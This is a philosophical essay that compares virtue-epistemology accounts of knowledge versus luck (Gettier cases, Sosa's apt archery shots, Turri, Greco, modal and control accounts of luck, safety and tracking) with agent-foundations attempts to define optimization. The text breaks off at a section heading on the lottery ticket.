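# Success from competence and success from luck: theories of knowledge and definitions of optimization

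## Two attempts to tell skill from luck

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long tried to explain how knowing something differs from merely being right about it, since a guess can also be right. Since the 1980s, virtue epistemologists have developed a family of answers in which a true belief is knowledge when the believer reached the truth through ability and not through luck.

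Agent foundations is a smaller and much younger field that grew out of worries about the safety of artificial intelligence. Its researchers try to give exact meanings to words such as "agent", "goal" and "optimization". Some define optimization as a system's tendency to reach a small set of target states from many starting points, even when it is disturbed along the way. A system that reaches a target state once by accident need not have this tendency.

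Both groups need to separate competence from luck, and neither can do it by looking at the success alone. Competence (philosophers also say "ability" or "skill") is a stable disposition to succeed at a kind of task under suitable conditions. A good darts player has this disposition, but a beginner without it can still hit the bullseye with her eyes shut.

### Justified, true, and still not knowledge

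Many philosophers once accepted that a person knows something if and only if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses, but Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified belief can still be true by luck.

Gettier starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, because good evidence sometimes misleads. The second is that if Smith is justified in believing one claim, deduces a second claim from it, and accepts that claim as a result, he is justified in believing it too.

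Suppose that Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

But the president's assurance was wrong, and Smith will get the job. Smith also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted. So his conclusion is true, although he deduced it from something false. He has good grounds for believing it, but he does not know it. Gettier explains that the belief is true because of the coins in Smith's pocket, while Smith bases it on the coins in Jones's.

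Philosophers soon produced more examples, and "Gettier case" became the general name for a justified belief that is true only by luck and so seems not to be knowledge. One of the best known comes from Roderick Chisholm, whose earlier definition of knowledge was among Gettier's targets. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gettier Problems*, you are standing outside a field and see what looks exactly like a sheep, so you believe that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog disguised as a sheep, but a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the hill in the middle of the field. Your belief is true, and your evidence is as good as people ordinarily have for believing that a sheep is present.

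The sheep case is useful because it lacks the contrivance of Smith's reasoning. You look and believe what you seem to see, without counting coins or deducing anything elaborate.

Smith and the onlooker have true beliefs and evidence for them, and they aren't careless, since Smith's logic is sound and the onlooker's eyes work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gettier cases share two features: the justification is fallible, and luck brings the justification and the truth together. Fallibility alone can hardly be why Smith and the onlooker lack knowledge, because almost everything people count as knowledge rests on evidence that could have misled them. Luck is the more likely reason. In each story, bad luck (a mistaken president, a disguised dog) would have led the believer to a false belief, but unrelated good luck makes the belief true. The believer uses a real ability,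 but he reaches the truth through luck rather than through that ability.

That last sentence is close to the virtue epistemologists' own diagnosis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* (1999), the movement began with a paper in which Ernest Sosa took a virtue to be a stable disposition, innate or acquired, to reliably achieve some good. An intellectual virtue reliably achieves an intellectual good such as truth. For Sosa and those closest to him, good eyesight and a good memory qualify; others in the movement look more to traits of character such as open-mindedness. Knowledge, on Sosa's proposal, is true belief grounded in such virtues. He explains the standing of a belief by the abilities of the person who holds it. This was new, because other theorists had started from properties of the belief, such as its evidence and its logical ties to other beliefs,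 and worked towards the person. Sosa later called a performance "apt" when it succeeds because of the performer's competence.

Epistemologists have not agreed on this repair or any other, partly because the diagnosis depends heavily on the notion of luck, and it is not obvious what luck is.

### What luck is

Duncan Pritchard has defended the most influential answer, the modal account. "Modal" refers to possibility, and the account uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A possible world is close to the actual world if the two are very similar. One way to find close worlds, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Luck*, is to make a small change to the actual world at the time of an event and see what happens to the event.

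According to Pritchard's 2005 formulation, as reported in Carter and Peterson's *The Modal Account of Luck Revisited*, a lucky event is one that actually happens but fails to happen in a large share of the closest possible worlds where the relevant conditions for the event are the same. If you win a lottery, those conditions are that you bought your ticket, the draw was fair and the odds were long. If they stay the same but the numbered balls tumble a little differently, you lose in nearly all the resulting worlds, so your win was luck.

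The clause about relevant conditions is needed to exclude worlds such as one in which a friend rigs the draw for you. That world may not be very far away, but it has no bearing on whether you won a fair draw by luck. Deciding how much to hold fixed is difficult, though, and Wayne Riggs objects that there is no non-arbitrary way to do it. Pritchard replies that luck is itself a vague notion and that an analysis shouldn't be more precise than the thing it analyses. That is a fair defence of the account as a description of how people use the word "luck". It helps less in settling disputed cases, since two people who hold different things fixed can both follow the account and reach opposite verdicts.

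In *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard (2020) argues that luck is different from improbability. Someone who plays the lottery will almost certainly lose, yet people count losing as bad luck, because the player would have won if a few balls had fallen in another configuration. He adds that people buy lottery tickets but don't bet on the North Korean football team to win the World Cup at similarly long odds, which he takes to show that a lottery win seems close while a North Korean victory seems far-fetched, though both are improbable.

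The example is a good one, but it conflicts with the 2005 wording. The loser also loses in nearly all the close worlds, so by that wording losing is not a matter of luck. To get the verdict he wants, Pritchard has to go by how near the nearest world is in which things turn out otherwise, not by how many such worlds there are. He does this elsewhere in the same paper, where he says that escaping a sniper's bullet by inches is luckier than escaping it by several feet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the "distance view" and the "proportion view". They usually agree, but they disagree about the losing ticket, because "this could easily have gone wrong" can mean either that it goes wrong in many of the nearby worlds or that it goes wrong in one very near world.

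The proportion view also needs a cut-off. Pritchard once put it at about half the close worlds, which rightly makes calling a coin toss correctly a lucky event. But someone who survives a round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, survives in most of the close worlds and still seems lucky. Neil Levy concludes that the more an event matters to someone, the smaller the share of close worlds in which it has to fail to count as lucky. E. J. Coffman objects that anyone who steps off a plane would then be lucky to be alive, since the stakes are enormous and there is always some chance of a crash.

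The main rival is the lack-of-control account of luck. In its simplest form, a significant event is lucky for a person if it is beyond that person's control. You won the lottery by luck because nothing you did influenced which balls came out. Riggs, in *Lack of Control Account of Luck*, traces one root of this view to the debate about moral luck, in which philosophers ask whether two people who acted the same way deserve different judgements when one act happened to turn out worse.

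Both accounts classify the lottery win and Smith's true belief as luck. In a close world, Smith has nine coins in his pocket and his belief is false. His inquiries also gave him no control over whether the number of coins in his own pocket would make his belief true.

The control and modal accounts disagree about the sunrise. Nobody controls it, so on the simple control account every sunrise is lucky, which is absurd. On the modal account it isn't lucky, because the sun rises in all the close worlds. Jennifer Lackey, who presses the sunrise objection, also has a case against the modal account. Sophie, who is dying, buries her treasure on an island, in the one patch where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing of this, wants to plant a rose bush there in memory of his mother. He picks the same patch for the same reason, digs, and finds the treasure. The story fixes both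 choices so firmly that he finds it in all the close worlds, yet the find still looks like luck.

Pritchard says Vincent's find is fortunate but not, strictly speaking, lucky. This looks like a relabelling, and few people who heard the story would stop calling the find lucky. Carter and Peterson instead amend the modal account to count all possible worlds, giving less weight to the more distant ones. Vincent's find then counts as lucky because he misses the treasure in so many remoter worlds. But someone has to choose the weights and the threshold, and many events that nobody would call lucky also fail to happen in remote worlds.

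Lackey describes a demolition worker who presses a button and brings down a warehouse as planned. Unknown to her, a mouse had chewed through the wires, and an accident restored the current just in time. Lackey takes the explosion to be both under the worker's control and lucky. Coffman and Levy answer that luck in getting the chance to do something does not make doing it lucky. A lifeguard who accidentally turns up for work very early and sees a swimmer drowning is lucky to be there, but if she then makes a competent rescue, she does not save the swimmer by luck. The lifeguard example is convincing, but it is less clear whether the demolition case is like it, since the accident with the wires was part of how the worker's action brought about the explosion.

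Pritchard calls the modal account the leading view, and it has the larger following in epistemology. It leads directly to the idea of a "safe" belief, one that could not easily have been false. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemic Luck*, critics have attacked both the modal and control accounts as applied to belief, and philosophers do not agree on exactly what epistemic luck is.

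### Optimization and outcomes reached by chance

In mathematics, solving an optimization problem means finding the value that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Researchers in agent foundations instead want to know what makes a physical process count as optimizing. Alex Flint opens his essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) with this question and answers that an optimizing system is one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances.

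There are other answers besides his. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the agent-foundations research group Dovetail, reports that no formal definition is generally accepted and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". The group wants a formal definition because it thinks the danger from powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their surroundings. Such a definition would let researchers say definitively what makes a system an optimizer. The group also hopes for practical methods of checking whether a system is one, and of working out how strongly and robustly it optimizes, and towards what.

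An observer who is free to pick the target afterwards can make any chance outcome look like skill. A dropped box of matches lands in one arrangement out of astronomically many, and if that arrangement is then named as the target, the spill looks extremely precise. The Dovetail page compares this with an old point about choice, that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. The group doesn't think the problem is fatal, but it does expect a good definition to clear it up.

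Fixing the target beforehand helps to tell skill from luck, but it isn't enough. A person who wants to be rich and buys a lottery ticket has a target, and once in many millions of draws the ticket makes them rich. A program that prints random digits will occasionally print the right answer to a sum. If a single success were sufficient, both would count as optimizers whenever they succeeded, and the definition would be useless for predicting what either will do next. So a definition has to include something besides the result of one run, and much of the disagreement is about what to include.

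Operations research, the mathematical study of planning and decision-making, has a separate subject called "robust optimization" that could be confused with Flint's. As *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) explains, a planner who is unsure of some of the numbers in a problem specifies a set of values those numbers might take, then chooses the decision that does best in the worst case. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026), a more recent paper, is about choosing that set with the decision in mind. In this field, robustness is a property of a plan made under uncertainty, while Flint asks whether a physical system keeps heading for the same place after something knocks it off course.

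Do virtue epistemologists and the researchers who define optimization draw the same line between competence and luck? They could disagree about cases, with one side attributing to luck a success that the other attributes to competence. They could also agree about every case for different reasons, and then a new example might divide them. Because Gettier was writing about belief and Flint about physical systems, answering the question requires analyzing each side's tests and applying them to the other side's cases.

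## Success because of ability

In *Knowing full well*, Sosa (2008) treats a belief as a performance that we can assess much as we assess an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it manifests the archer's skill (whether or not it hits), and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. Likewise, a belief is accurate if it is true and adroit if it manifests intellectual competence. An apt belief is therefore true because the believer formed it competently. Sosa takes such belief to be the basic kind of knowledge.

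### Three archers

A skilled archer can shoot well and still miss because a gust of wind blows the arrow off course. Her shot is then adroit but not accurate. On Sosa's account, it still manifests her skill, because the arrow's angle, direction and speed as it left the bow would have taken it to the bullseye in normal conditions. The epistemic counterpart is a justified false belief, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job.

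Now suppose that a second gust blows the arrow back and it hits the bullseye. This shot is both accurate and adroit, but Sosa denies that it is apt, because the hit does not manifest the archer's skill. Gettier's case of Smith has the same structure. The president's false assurance misleads Smith, but his belief turns out to be true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he has not counted.

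If the air is still and the archer hits the target because she shot well, her shot is apt. Similarly, Smith's belief that Jones has ten coins in his pocket is knowledge if he formed it by counting the coins.

| Shot | Accurate | Adroit | Apt | Counterpart in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gust blows a skilled shot off course | No | Yes | No | Justified false belief |
| A second gust blows it back onto the target | Yes | Yes | No | Gettier case |
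| A skilled shot hits in still air | Yes | Yes | Yes | Knowledge |
| A beginner's wild shot happens to hit | Yes | No | No | Lucky guess |

The scheme covers more than people. Sosa says that a heart performs well in helping the blood circulate, and a thermostat in keeping a room comfortable. A bridge gets credit for withstanding a storm if it does so because of its own state and construction. He adds that human beings differ from these things in acting for reasons, but a performance can be accurate, adroit or apt without being done for reasons.

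Success because of ability does not require a worthwhile aim. Sosa describes a man who draws a circle in the sand by his feet, shoots at it and hits it. The shot is accurate, even though nobody had any interest in his hitting the circle. Someone who shoots at an attacker's head in self-defence and hits the shoulder instead has made a worse shot, but a more valuable one, since it stops the attack without killing anyone.

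Sosa uses the scheme to answer the question in Plato's *Meno* of why knowledge is better than true belief, when a true belief about the way to Larissa will get a traveller there just as well. He answers that success through competence is a better performance than success by luck, and that knowledge is a case of success through competence.

### Explaining the belief and explaining its truth

The word "because" is the difficult part of the definition of aptness. If the archer whose arrow meets two gusts had aimed badly, the same gusts would have carried the arrow away from the target, so her skill is one of the causes of the hit. If aptness required only that skill be a cause of success, her shot would be apt and Smith would have knowledge.

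The virtue epistemologist Linda Zagzebski answered by distinguishing having a belief because of one's intellectual virtues from having the truth because of them. John Turri's *Manifest Failure* retells her case of Mary, who looks into the living room, sees a man in her husband's chair and believes that her husband is in the room. The man is her husband's brother, whom she had no reason to think was in the country. Her husband is dozing in another chair, out of her sight. According to Zagzebski, Mary has her belief because of her virtues, and the belief is true, but her virtues are not why she has the truth.

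Sosa draws much the same distinction. A competence can explain why a belief exists without explaining why it is true, just as, in Turri's example, a carpenter's skill explains why a house exists but not why its owners abandoned it. This seems to fit Mary well, since she formed her belief through her eyesight and attentiveness, but it was true because of her husband's choice of chair.

Turri then describes a case in which the believer's competence does explain the truth of his belief. Sherlock Holmes has worked out that Dr Hubble poisoned Miss Woodbury. The crime scene would lead a competent but less brilliant detective to conclude that the murderer has a limp, and Holmes sees that Watson is heading for this conclusion. Watson is proceeding so competently that Holmes can't bear to see him discouraged. Holmes therefore disguises himself and kicks Hubble hard enough to give him a permanent limp.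 Watson finishes his inspection and announces that the murderer has a limp.

Watson is right that the murderer has a limp because he was competent, since Holmes would not otherwise have kicked Hubble. Yet Watson doesn't know that the murderer has a limp. A person's competence can make his belief true without giving him knowledge, so the account has to specify how competence must make a belief true for the belief to be knowledge.

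### Success that manifests a competence

Turri models the right kind of route on how ordinary objects manifest their dispositions. A baby knocks a glass off a table, and the glass breaks because it is fragile. Someone knocks a glass carafe off a table, and Turri catches it because he knows that glass is fragile. The carafe stays whole because it is fragile, too, but only the breaking manifests fragility. The carafe's fragility merely helped to keep it whole.

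People make this distinction easily in other settings. The baseball player Albert Pujols hit home runs because of his power, and opposing teams deliberately walked him to first base for the same reason, but only the home runs manifested his power.

Turri's example of the microwave ovens comes closest to a Gettier case. One oven heats a cup of water in the normal way until it boils. Another starts to heat the water, but its microwaves set fire to a badly insulated wire. The fire disables the part that produces the microwaves and then boils the water. In both cases the oven's operation causes the water to boil, but only the oven that works normally boils the water. In the faulty oven, bad luck stops the heating and good luck makes the water boil anyway, just as one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back.

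So Turri proposes that a person knows something if and only if their having a true belief about it manifests their cognitive competence. Watson's true belief manifests Holmes's kindness (and his kick), and Mary's is like the boiling of the water by the fire. Sosa mentioned this formulation in a 2007 book without adopting it, but in *Knowing full well* he also describes an apt shot as one whose success manifests the archer's competence.

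On this proposal, when two gusts carry a shot to the target, its release manifests skill but its accuracy does not. Similarly, Smith reasons competently at every step, but his being right does not manifest that competence.

### Ability as the salient cause

John Greco, another virtue epistemologist, also holds that a person who knows something believes the truth because of an ability, but he explains "because" by how people pick out causes. When a house burns down, people say that a candle caused the fire and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. They cite the salient (most noticeable) factor.

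According to Turri, Greco's 2003 account sets two conditions for believing the truth because of one's abilities. The abilities must be an important and necessary part of the causes of the true belief, and no other factor may stand out more in the explanation. Abilities stand out by default, but something abnormal can stand out more. In Greco's example, a trusted colleague, Nogot, arrives in a new Ford and tells Sarah it is his, so she believes that someone in her office owns a Ford. Nogot is playing a joke on her and owns no Ford, but Havit, a clerk on his first day in the office, does own one. Greco says that Sarah believes the truth because of Havit's car and not because of her good eyesight or her care in trusting people.

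Critics found this hard to accept, since Sarah's abilities obviously contribute to her success. Greco suggested that the abilities must be the most salient part of the explanation, which gives Sarah's abilities some role while still implying that she lacks knowledge. But this requirement would also deny knowledge to anyone who learns something mainly thanks to a well-informed stranger, like the visitor to Chicago whom Jennifer Lackey describes. Greco later said that a person's abilities need only be "appropriately involved". Turri finds this plausible but points out that it doesn't solve the original problem, since the "because" condition was supposed to explain what makes involvement appropriate.

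Preston Greene's *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?* uses a hand of poker to show a further problem with salience. Annie Duke, an expert player, reads her opponent's betting and body language and correctly concludes that his hand is weaker than hers. She calls his bet with two cards still to come. She will lose only if one of them is the king of spades and the other is not an ace, so her chance of winning is over 95 percent. If a two and a three come up, everyone attributes her win to skill. Suppose instead that the king of spades comes up and then an ace, which had about a 7 percent chance of coming up, saves her. The ace is a lucky event and one of the main causes of her win, and it stands out far more than anything she did.

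Greene argues that Annie still wins through skill. Her call was a good one partly because a king and an ace together would win her the hand. If the ace had come up before the king, nobody would have gasped, and if the dealer had turned both cards over together, she would never have seemed to be losing. The order in which the cards appear can't affect whether she won by skill. Greene concludes that Greco has described what guides people's judgements about luck, which are sometimes mistaken, but not what makes a success due to luck.

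The argument about the order of the cards is persuasive, but the argument that the winning combinations include king and ace is weaker. In an ordinary game of Texas hold'em, 45 cards would be unseen at this point, which makes 990 possible pairs. Annie wins with 949 of them, and only three of those 949 contain both the king of spades and an ace. She would have called just as readily if those three pairs had been losers, so they have almost no bearing on how skilled her decision was.

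Greene also has a version for archers. An archer shoots down a long tunnel with a fan on each side, and she knows that each fan has a 10 percent chance of blowing. She reasons that she should aim straight, because there will be no wind 81 percent of the time and both fans will blow and cancel out 1 percent of the time, so a good shot has an 82 percent chance of hitting. If both fans blow and the arrow hits, Greene thinks the hit is due to the archer's skill, although the arrow's path is the same as in Sosa's example.

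On his account, whether a success is due to ability depends on the possibilities on which the performer bases the performance. Sosa's archer assumes that there will be no gusts, while the archer in the tunnel has allowed for them. Likewise, if Annie had called because she thought she couldn't lose, the ace would have saved her by luck. But performers can't take credit for everything they allow for. If a dog catches the arrow, runs about with it and drops it on the target, the hit isn't due to skill in archery, because archery involves dealing with wind but not with dogs.

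This handles some beliefs well. Suppose the onlooker who sees the disguised dog also knows that the farmer always keeps sheep in that field, and believes for both reasons that a sheep is there. The sheep behind the hill then makes her belief true in a way she had allowed for, and she plausibly knows. But the tunnel case is less clear than Greene suggests. The archer deserves credit for a good decision and a good release, yet one could grant this and still say that the fans saved her shot on this occasion. An 82 percent chance of success shows that she shot well, but not what brought this arrow to the target.

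### The climber who lets go

Philosophers of action have struggled with the same difficulty about causes. On a simple causal theory, which Donald Davidson developed, a person acts intentionally when the right beliefs and desires cause what they do. Davidson himself found a counterexample. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They have caused the result he wanted, but he never chose to let go, and he didn't do it intentionally.

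Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right cause produces the right effect in the wrong way. Such chains also occur in perception. Paul Grice held that a person sees an object only if the object causes her experience. But if a surgeon looks at a clock and, because of what he sees, stimulates a patient's brain so that she seems to see a clock, she doesn't see the clock even though it caused her experience. Watson's belief is the same kind of case, since his competence causes him to be right by way of a kick.

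Sosa (2015), in *On Metaphysical Analysis*, treats deviance in action, perception and knowledge as one problem and offers manifestation as the solution to all three. The climber's loosened grip does not manifest any ability to carry out his intentions, and the patient's experience does not manifest her ability to see.

Salience also gives the right result for the climber, but only because an attack of nerves is abnormal and therefore stands out. If a climber panicked like this whenever he thought of dropping someone, the panic would be normal for him and would not stand out, yet his letting go would still not be intentional. Salience depends on how usual a causal route is, not on whether it runs through an ability. In this respect, manifestation is the better reading of "because".

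Di Nucci (2013) gives a more radical response in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, arguing that philosophers should stop trying to rescue causal theories of action from deviant chains and start from the idea that control identifies agency. He takes up Harry Frankfurt's notion of guidance. A driver coasting downhill may do nothing for a while, but the car's movement is under her guidance if she is ready to brake or steer when necessary. The climber has no such guidance over his trembling hand, and this explains his case better than any appeal to causes. Guidance is harder to extend to archery, because the archer loses all control of the arrow once she releases it, yet her hit in still air is the standard example of an apt performance.

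### Is "manifests" an explanation?

Turri treats manifestation as primitive, meaning that he uses it to explain other notions without defining it and relies on the understanding that people already have of it. Critics called Zagzebski's "because of" obscure, and she admitted that she had no account of it. Turri offers "manifests" as the remedy, but a critic could say that this word is just as obscure.

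Turri has a reasonable reply. Every explanation has to stop somewhere, and people can tell the breaking glass from the rescued carafe without any theory and without having thought about knowledge. That makes manifestation a better stopping point than a special sense of "because" that philosophers introduced to deal with Gettier cases. Turri can also distinguish ways in which an outcome fails to manifest a disposition. It may be the wrong kind of outcome, as staying whole is for fragility. Or it may be the right kind, as boiling is for a microwave's power, but something intervenes, as in the faulty oven. He thinks Gettier cases fail because something intervenes.

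Turri also claims that manifestation explains how people can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. Hans brings 100 copies of his handout to a talk, counts 53 people, and concludes that he has enough. Only 52 people are present, because one man changed seats and Hans counted him twice, but the conclusion is true. Hans surely knows that he has enough copies, yet Gilbert Harman's solution to the Gettier problem, that reasoning from a false belief never gives knowledge, implies that he doesn't. Turri says that Hans's being right manifests his competence despite the false belief.

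But Smith also reasons competently from a false belief, and his being right is supposed not to manifest competence. The difference between him and Hans seems to need further explanation. Hans had 48 copies to spare, so he would still have been right if he had miscounted by a dozen or if twenty more people had come. Smith would have been wrong with one more coin in his pocket. Comparing what happened with what could easily have happened explains the difference without appealing to manifestation, and is more informative than saying that only one of the successes manifests competence.

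Hetherington (2012) raises a different objection, that requiring manifestation amounts to requiring infallibility. Turri's answer would then miss the point, because Gettier raised his problem for people who accept that justification is fallible. This objection seems too strong, since a competence can manifest itself in one success and still fail on another occasion, as a good archer sometimes misses. No false belief can be a success that manifests competence, but that is because a false belief isn't a success. Hetherington would be right if Turri required the competence itself to be infallible, but Turri requires only that it be reliable.

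Dixon (2020) reports that Turri later dropped even that requirement and allowed achievements that come from unreliable abilities, such as a child's first step or a rookie golfer's first par. These do look like achievements. But a view that gives up reliability can no longer use an archer's record to distinguish her skill from a run of luck, so it must rely entirely on "manifests" to make the distinction.

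Another way to avoid the problem is to change what the competence aims at. McKinnon describes Lisa Miracchi's "direct" virtue epistemology as a rival to the usual "indirect" kind, in which the believer's skill aims at true belief. On Miracchi's view, the competence is a competence to know. When it succeeds, the result is knowledge, so she doesn't have to explain how a competence and a truth must be connected to produce it. But because her explanation already relies on the idea of knowledge, we can't use it to find out whether Smith knows.

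A primitive notion is fine as long as people agree about when it applies, and they do agree about glasses, home runs and Watson. They are less likely to agree about whether the archer's hit in the tunnel manifests her skill if both fans blew. If they disagree, Turri's account gives them nothing further to check.

### Seat, shape and situation

In his later work, Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts, which must all be in place for the competence to manifest itself. Brogaard explains in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* that a person must have the relevant skill, such as vision; be in proper shape, for instance awake, sober and wearing her glasses; and be well situated, with good light and nothing blocking her view. The skill, called the seat, is the innermost part and stays with the person when the other parts are missing. An archer who falls asleep keeps the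 seat of her competence but loses the shape. If a gale starts while she is awake and ready, she keeps the seat and shape but loses the situation.

The division of competence into seat, shape and situation explains an ordinary ambiguity. "She can hit that target" is true of a drunk champion archer if it refers to her seat, and false if it refers to her complete competence. The division also helps to explain why the shot that meets two gusts is not apt. The archer's seat and shape are excellent, but her situation becomes unfavorable while the arrow is in the air, so she lacks the complete competence that the hit would have to manifest.

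Much now depends on what counts as a good enough shape and situation. Turri rejects the rule that a competence can manifest itself only in normal conditions, because Tiger Woods won the U.S. Open with a damaged knee and several fractures in his leg. Woods was in terrible shape, yet the victory manifested his skill, perhaps more than an easy win would have. A defender of Sosa could say that Woods's shape was still good enough. That is probably true, but the main evidence for it is that he won through skill, and the notion of good shape was supposed to help us judge whether he did.

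Greene makes a more promising suggestion in a remark about competitions, which is to ask what kinds of interference would entitle an archer to shoot again. If archers expect one another to cope with a steady breeze but allow a repeat shot when a dog runs off with the arrow, their practice shows which situations are suitable for archery. There are no such agreed rules for forming beliefs. Whether someone who misreads a road sign in fog was in a suitable situation for reading signs depends on how much fog people expect a reader to manage.

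In *Robust Virtue Epistemology and the Ontology of Complete Competences*, Gómez Alonso (2021) asks whether competences are intrinsic to the person or depend partly on things outside them. The archer's case suggests that her seat and shape are intrinsic, but that her complete competence depends partly on the field. If she moves from a calm field to a stormy one, nothing in her changes, but she loses her complete competence. This fits awkwardly with the idea that apt success is to the performer's credit, since she did not make the air still.

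### Grades above aptness

Sosa answers the last point by arguing that a good performer takes the conditions into account. He replaces his archer with a huntress, Diana. An archer in a contest must shoot when her turn comes, but Diana can decide not to shoot if the animal is too far away or the wind is too strong. Her shot is "meta-apt" if she takes an appropriate risk because she is competent at choosing shots.

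A shot can be apt without being meta-apt. Suppose a hunter has been drinking and it is stormy, but he shoots anyway. He happens to be just sober enough, the wind happens to drop, and his marksmanship brings the animal down. The shot is apt, since Sosa says it doesn't matter how fragile the competence or its conditions were, so long as they were in place. But it is not meta-apt, because the hunter should not have taken it. Conversely, if a hunter judges the risk well, shoots and misses, his shot is meta-apt but not apt.

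A shot is "fully apt" when it is apt because it is meta-apt. Diana's shot is fully apt if she hits the animal through marksmanship, and her marksmanship is up to the task because she picked the shot well. A shot can be both apt and meta-apt without being fully apt, since the two might coincide by luck.

Sosa introduces this second level partly to deal with people who suspend judgement. Someone with too little evidence ought to form no belief, but then they have made no attempt at truth, so the three original terms don't apply. Suspending judgement can instead be assessed like Diana's decision to hold her fire, which aims to avoid a miss and can show good or bad judgement.

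Sosa builds his grades of knowledge from these levels. Animal knowledge is apt belief, which someone can have just by using good eyes in good light. Reflective knowledge adds an apt belief that the first belief is apt. To know something "full well", a person must have a belief that is apt because she competently judged her chances of being right. In an example Brogaard uses, a person at dusk may be able to know full well that the object ahead is a car, but ought to suspend judgement about whether it is black, because dark blue cars look black in that light.

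These grades don't obviously form a ranking. Jack Lyons, whom Brogaard discusses, asks in what sense the higher grades are superior, since memory and eyesight also give different kinds of knowledge and nobody ranks those. Brogaard replies that the higher the grade, the more of the success is creditable to the knower. *Can Performance Epistemology Explain Higher Epistemic Value?* is more critical of Sosa. It considers people such as the unwitting clairvoyant, who has true beliefs through a power she doesn't know she has, and whose beliefs seem to lack some value that other people's have. It argues that general truths about performance can't explain this value or guarantee that it is a higher one.

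The archer in a contest gives the doubters some support. She doesn't choose when to shoot, so she gets no credit for choosing well, but her bullseye is as good a shot as Diana's. Choosing her shots well may make Diana a better hunter without making her shot any better. If so, a person who knows full well is a better inquirer than one who merely knows, but her belief isn't necessarily a better piece of knowledge.

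In 2021 Sosa added a top grade, which Brogaard calls securely reflective knowledge. It requires the knower's judgement of her own competence to be safe, meaning that she could not too easily have kept trusting herself after she stopped being competent. Sosa requires safety only at this grade. Brogaard suspects that he put the requirement there because philosophers disagree about a driver who sees the one real barn in an area full of fakes. On Sosa's view, the driver has at least animal knowledge that he is looking at a barn. Other epistemologists require safety for all knowledge, and on their view he doesn't know this.

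## Success in nearby possible situations: the safety condition

Some epistemologists hold that a person knows something only if her belief is safe, meaning that it is true and could not easily have been false. Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, collects several versions of this condition. In Sosa's 1999 version, a belief is safe if the person would not easily hold it without its being true. John Hawthorne suggests that people in Gettier cases lack knowledge because the way they formed their belief could very easily have led them into error. In Pritchard's 2005 version, if a person knows something, then her belief is true in nearly all, if not all, of the close possible worlds in which she forms it in the same way.

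The safety condition includes the words "in the same way" because people can reach the same belief by good or bad methods. In *Luck and normative achievements*, Guindon (2025) imagines that you correctly guess that Anna is a Libra. Normally you ask people for their star signs, and they answer truthfully. If you hadn't guessed, you would have asked Anna and come to believe the same thing, so your belief could not easily have been false. To show what is wrong with your belief, we have to compare it only with other guesses, which are usually wrong.

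Strictly, the safety condition must also cover other beliefs that the same method might have produced on the question if it is to handle this example. Anna's birthday could not easily have been different, so you are right in every close world in which you guess that she is a Libra. Your guess is unsafe only if we also count close worlds in which you guess that she is a Leo. Pritchard has acknowledged that truths that could not easily have been false pose a problem for safety.

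Worlds in which the person forms no belief should not count against her. Pritchard admits that his account of luck does not guarantee this. If the lucky event is having a true belief, that event also fails to occur in worlds where a cautious person suspends judgement, so her caution would make her true belief lucky. This is one reason he now starts from risk, because an assessment of risk concerns a particular bad outcome, in this case a false belief.

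Versions of the safety condition also differ in how many close worlds the belief must be true in. A strict version requires all of them, so one close world in which the same method leads to a false belief rules out knowledge. A lenient version requires only most of them. Guindon uses a combined version from Pritchard's later work, which requires the belief to be true in most close worlds and in all the very close ones.

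### Safety and tracking

Robert Nozick had proposed a different modal test in 1981. He held that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief tracks the truth. Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, sets out the two tests together:

- Tracking: if the claim were false, she would not believe it, and if it were true, she would believe it.
- Safety: if she believed the claim, it would be true.

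Nozick had to hold the method of forming the belief fixed too. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well. If he were ill or dead, other people would tell her that he was well to spare her feelings, so she would believe it anyway. She still knows that he is well, because if he weren't, she would not come to believe it by looking at him.

"If it were false, she would not believe it" is not equivalent to "if she believed it, it would be true". Swapping and negating the two parts of an ordinary if-then statement gives an equivalent statement, but this doesn't hold for statements about what would happen. For example, if you were a brain in a vat to which scientists were feeding experiences, you would still believe that you were not, so your belief does not track the truth. But a world with such vats is presumably remote, so the belief is true in all the close worlds and is therefore safe.

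On Nozick's account, then, you know that you have hands but not that you aren't a handless brain in a vat, although the second follows from the first. This conflicts with closure, the principle that people know what they competently deduce from things they know. Lara Crosas (2023), in *Modalized Robust Virtue Epistemology Defended*, gives this conflict as a reason to prefer safety, along with the trouble the tracking account has with knowledge gained by induction. But safety lets you know that you aren't a brain in a vat only if the possible situations in which you are one are remote, and a sceptic doubts that they are.

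A clock that runs backwards is a problem for both tests. Suppose that someone glances at it at half past four, when it happens to be right. A minute later it would have shown 4:29, so she would not have believed that it was half past four. Her belief tracks the truth and is true in all the close worlds where she holds it, but she does not know the time. Williams and Sinhababu, in *The Backward Clock, Truth-Tracking, and Safety*, use a backward clock against Nozick's analysis and against four versions of safety. *Non-Reductive Safety* replies that the more sophisticated versions of safety can handle the case. For example, if a version counts every belief that the same method might produce, her belief is unsafe, because a minute later she would have believed falsely that it was 4:29.

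### The lottery ticket

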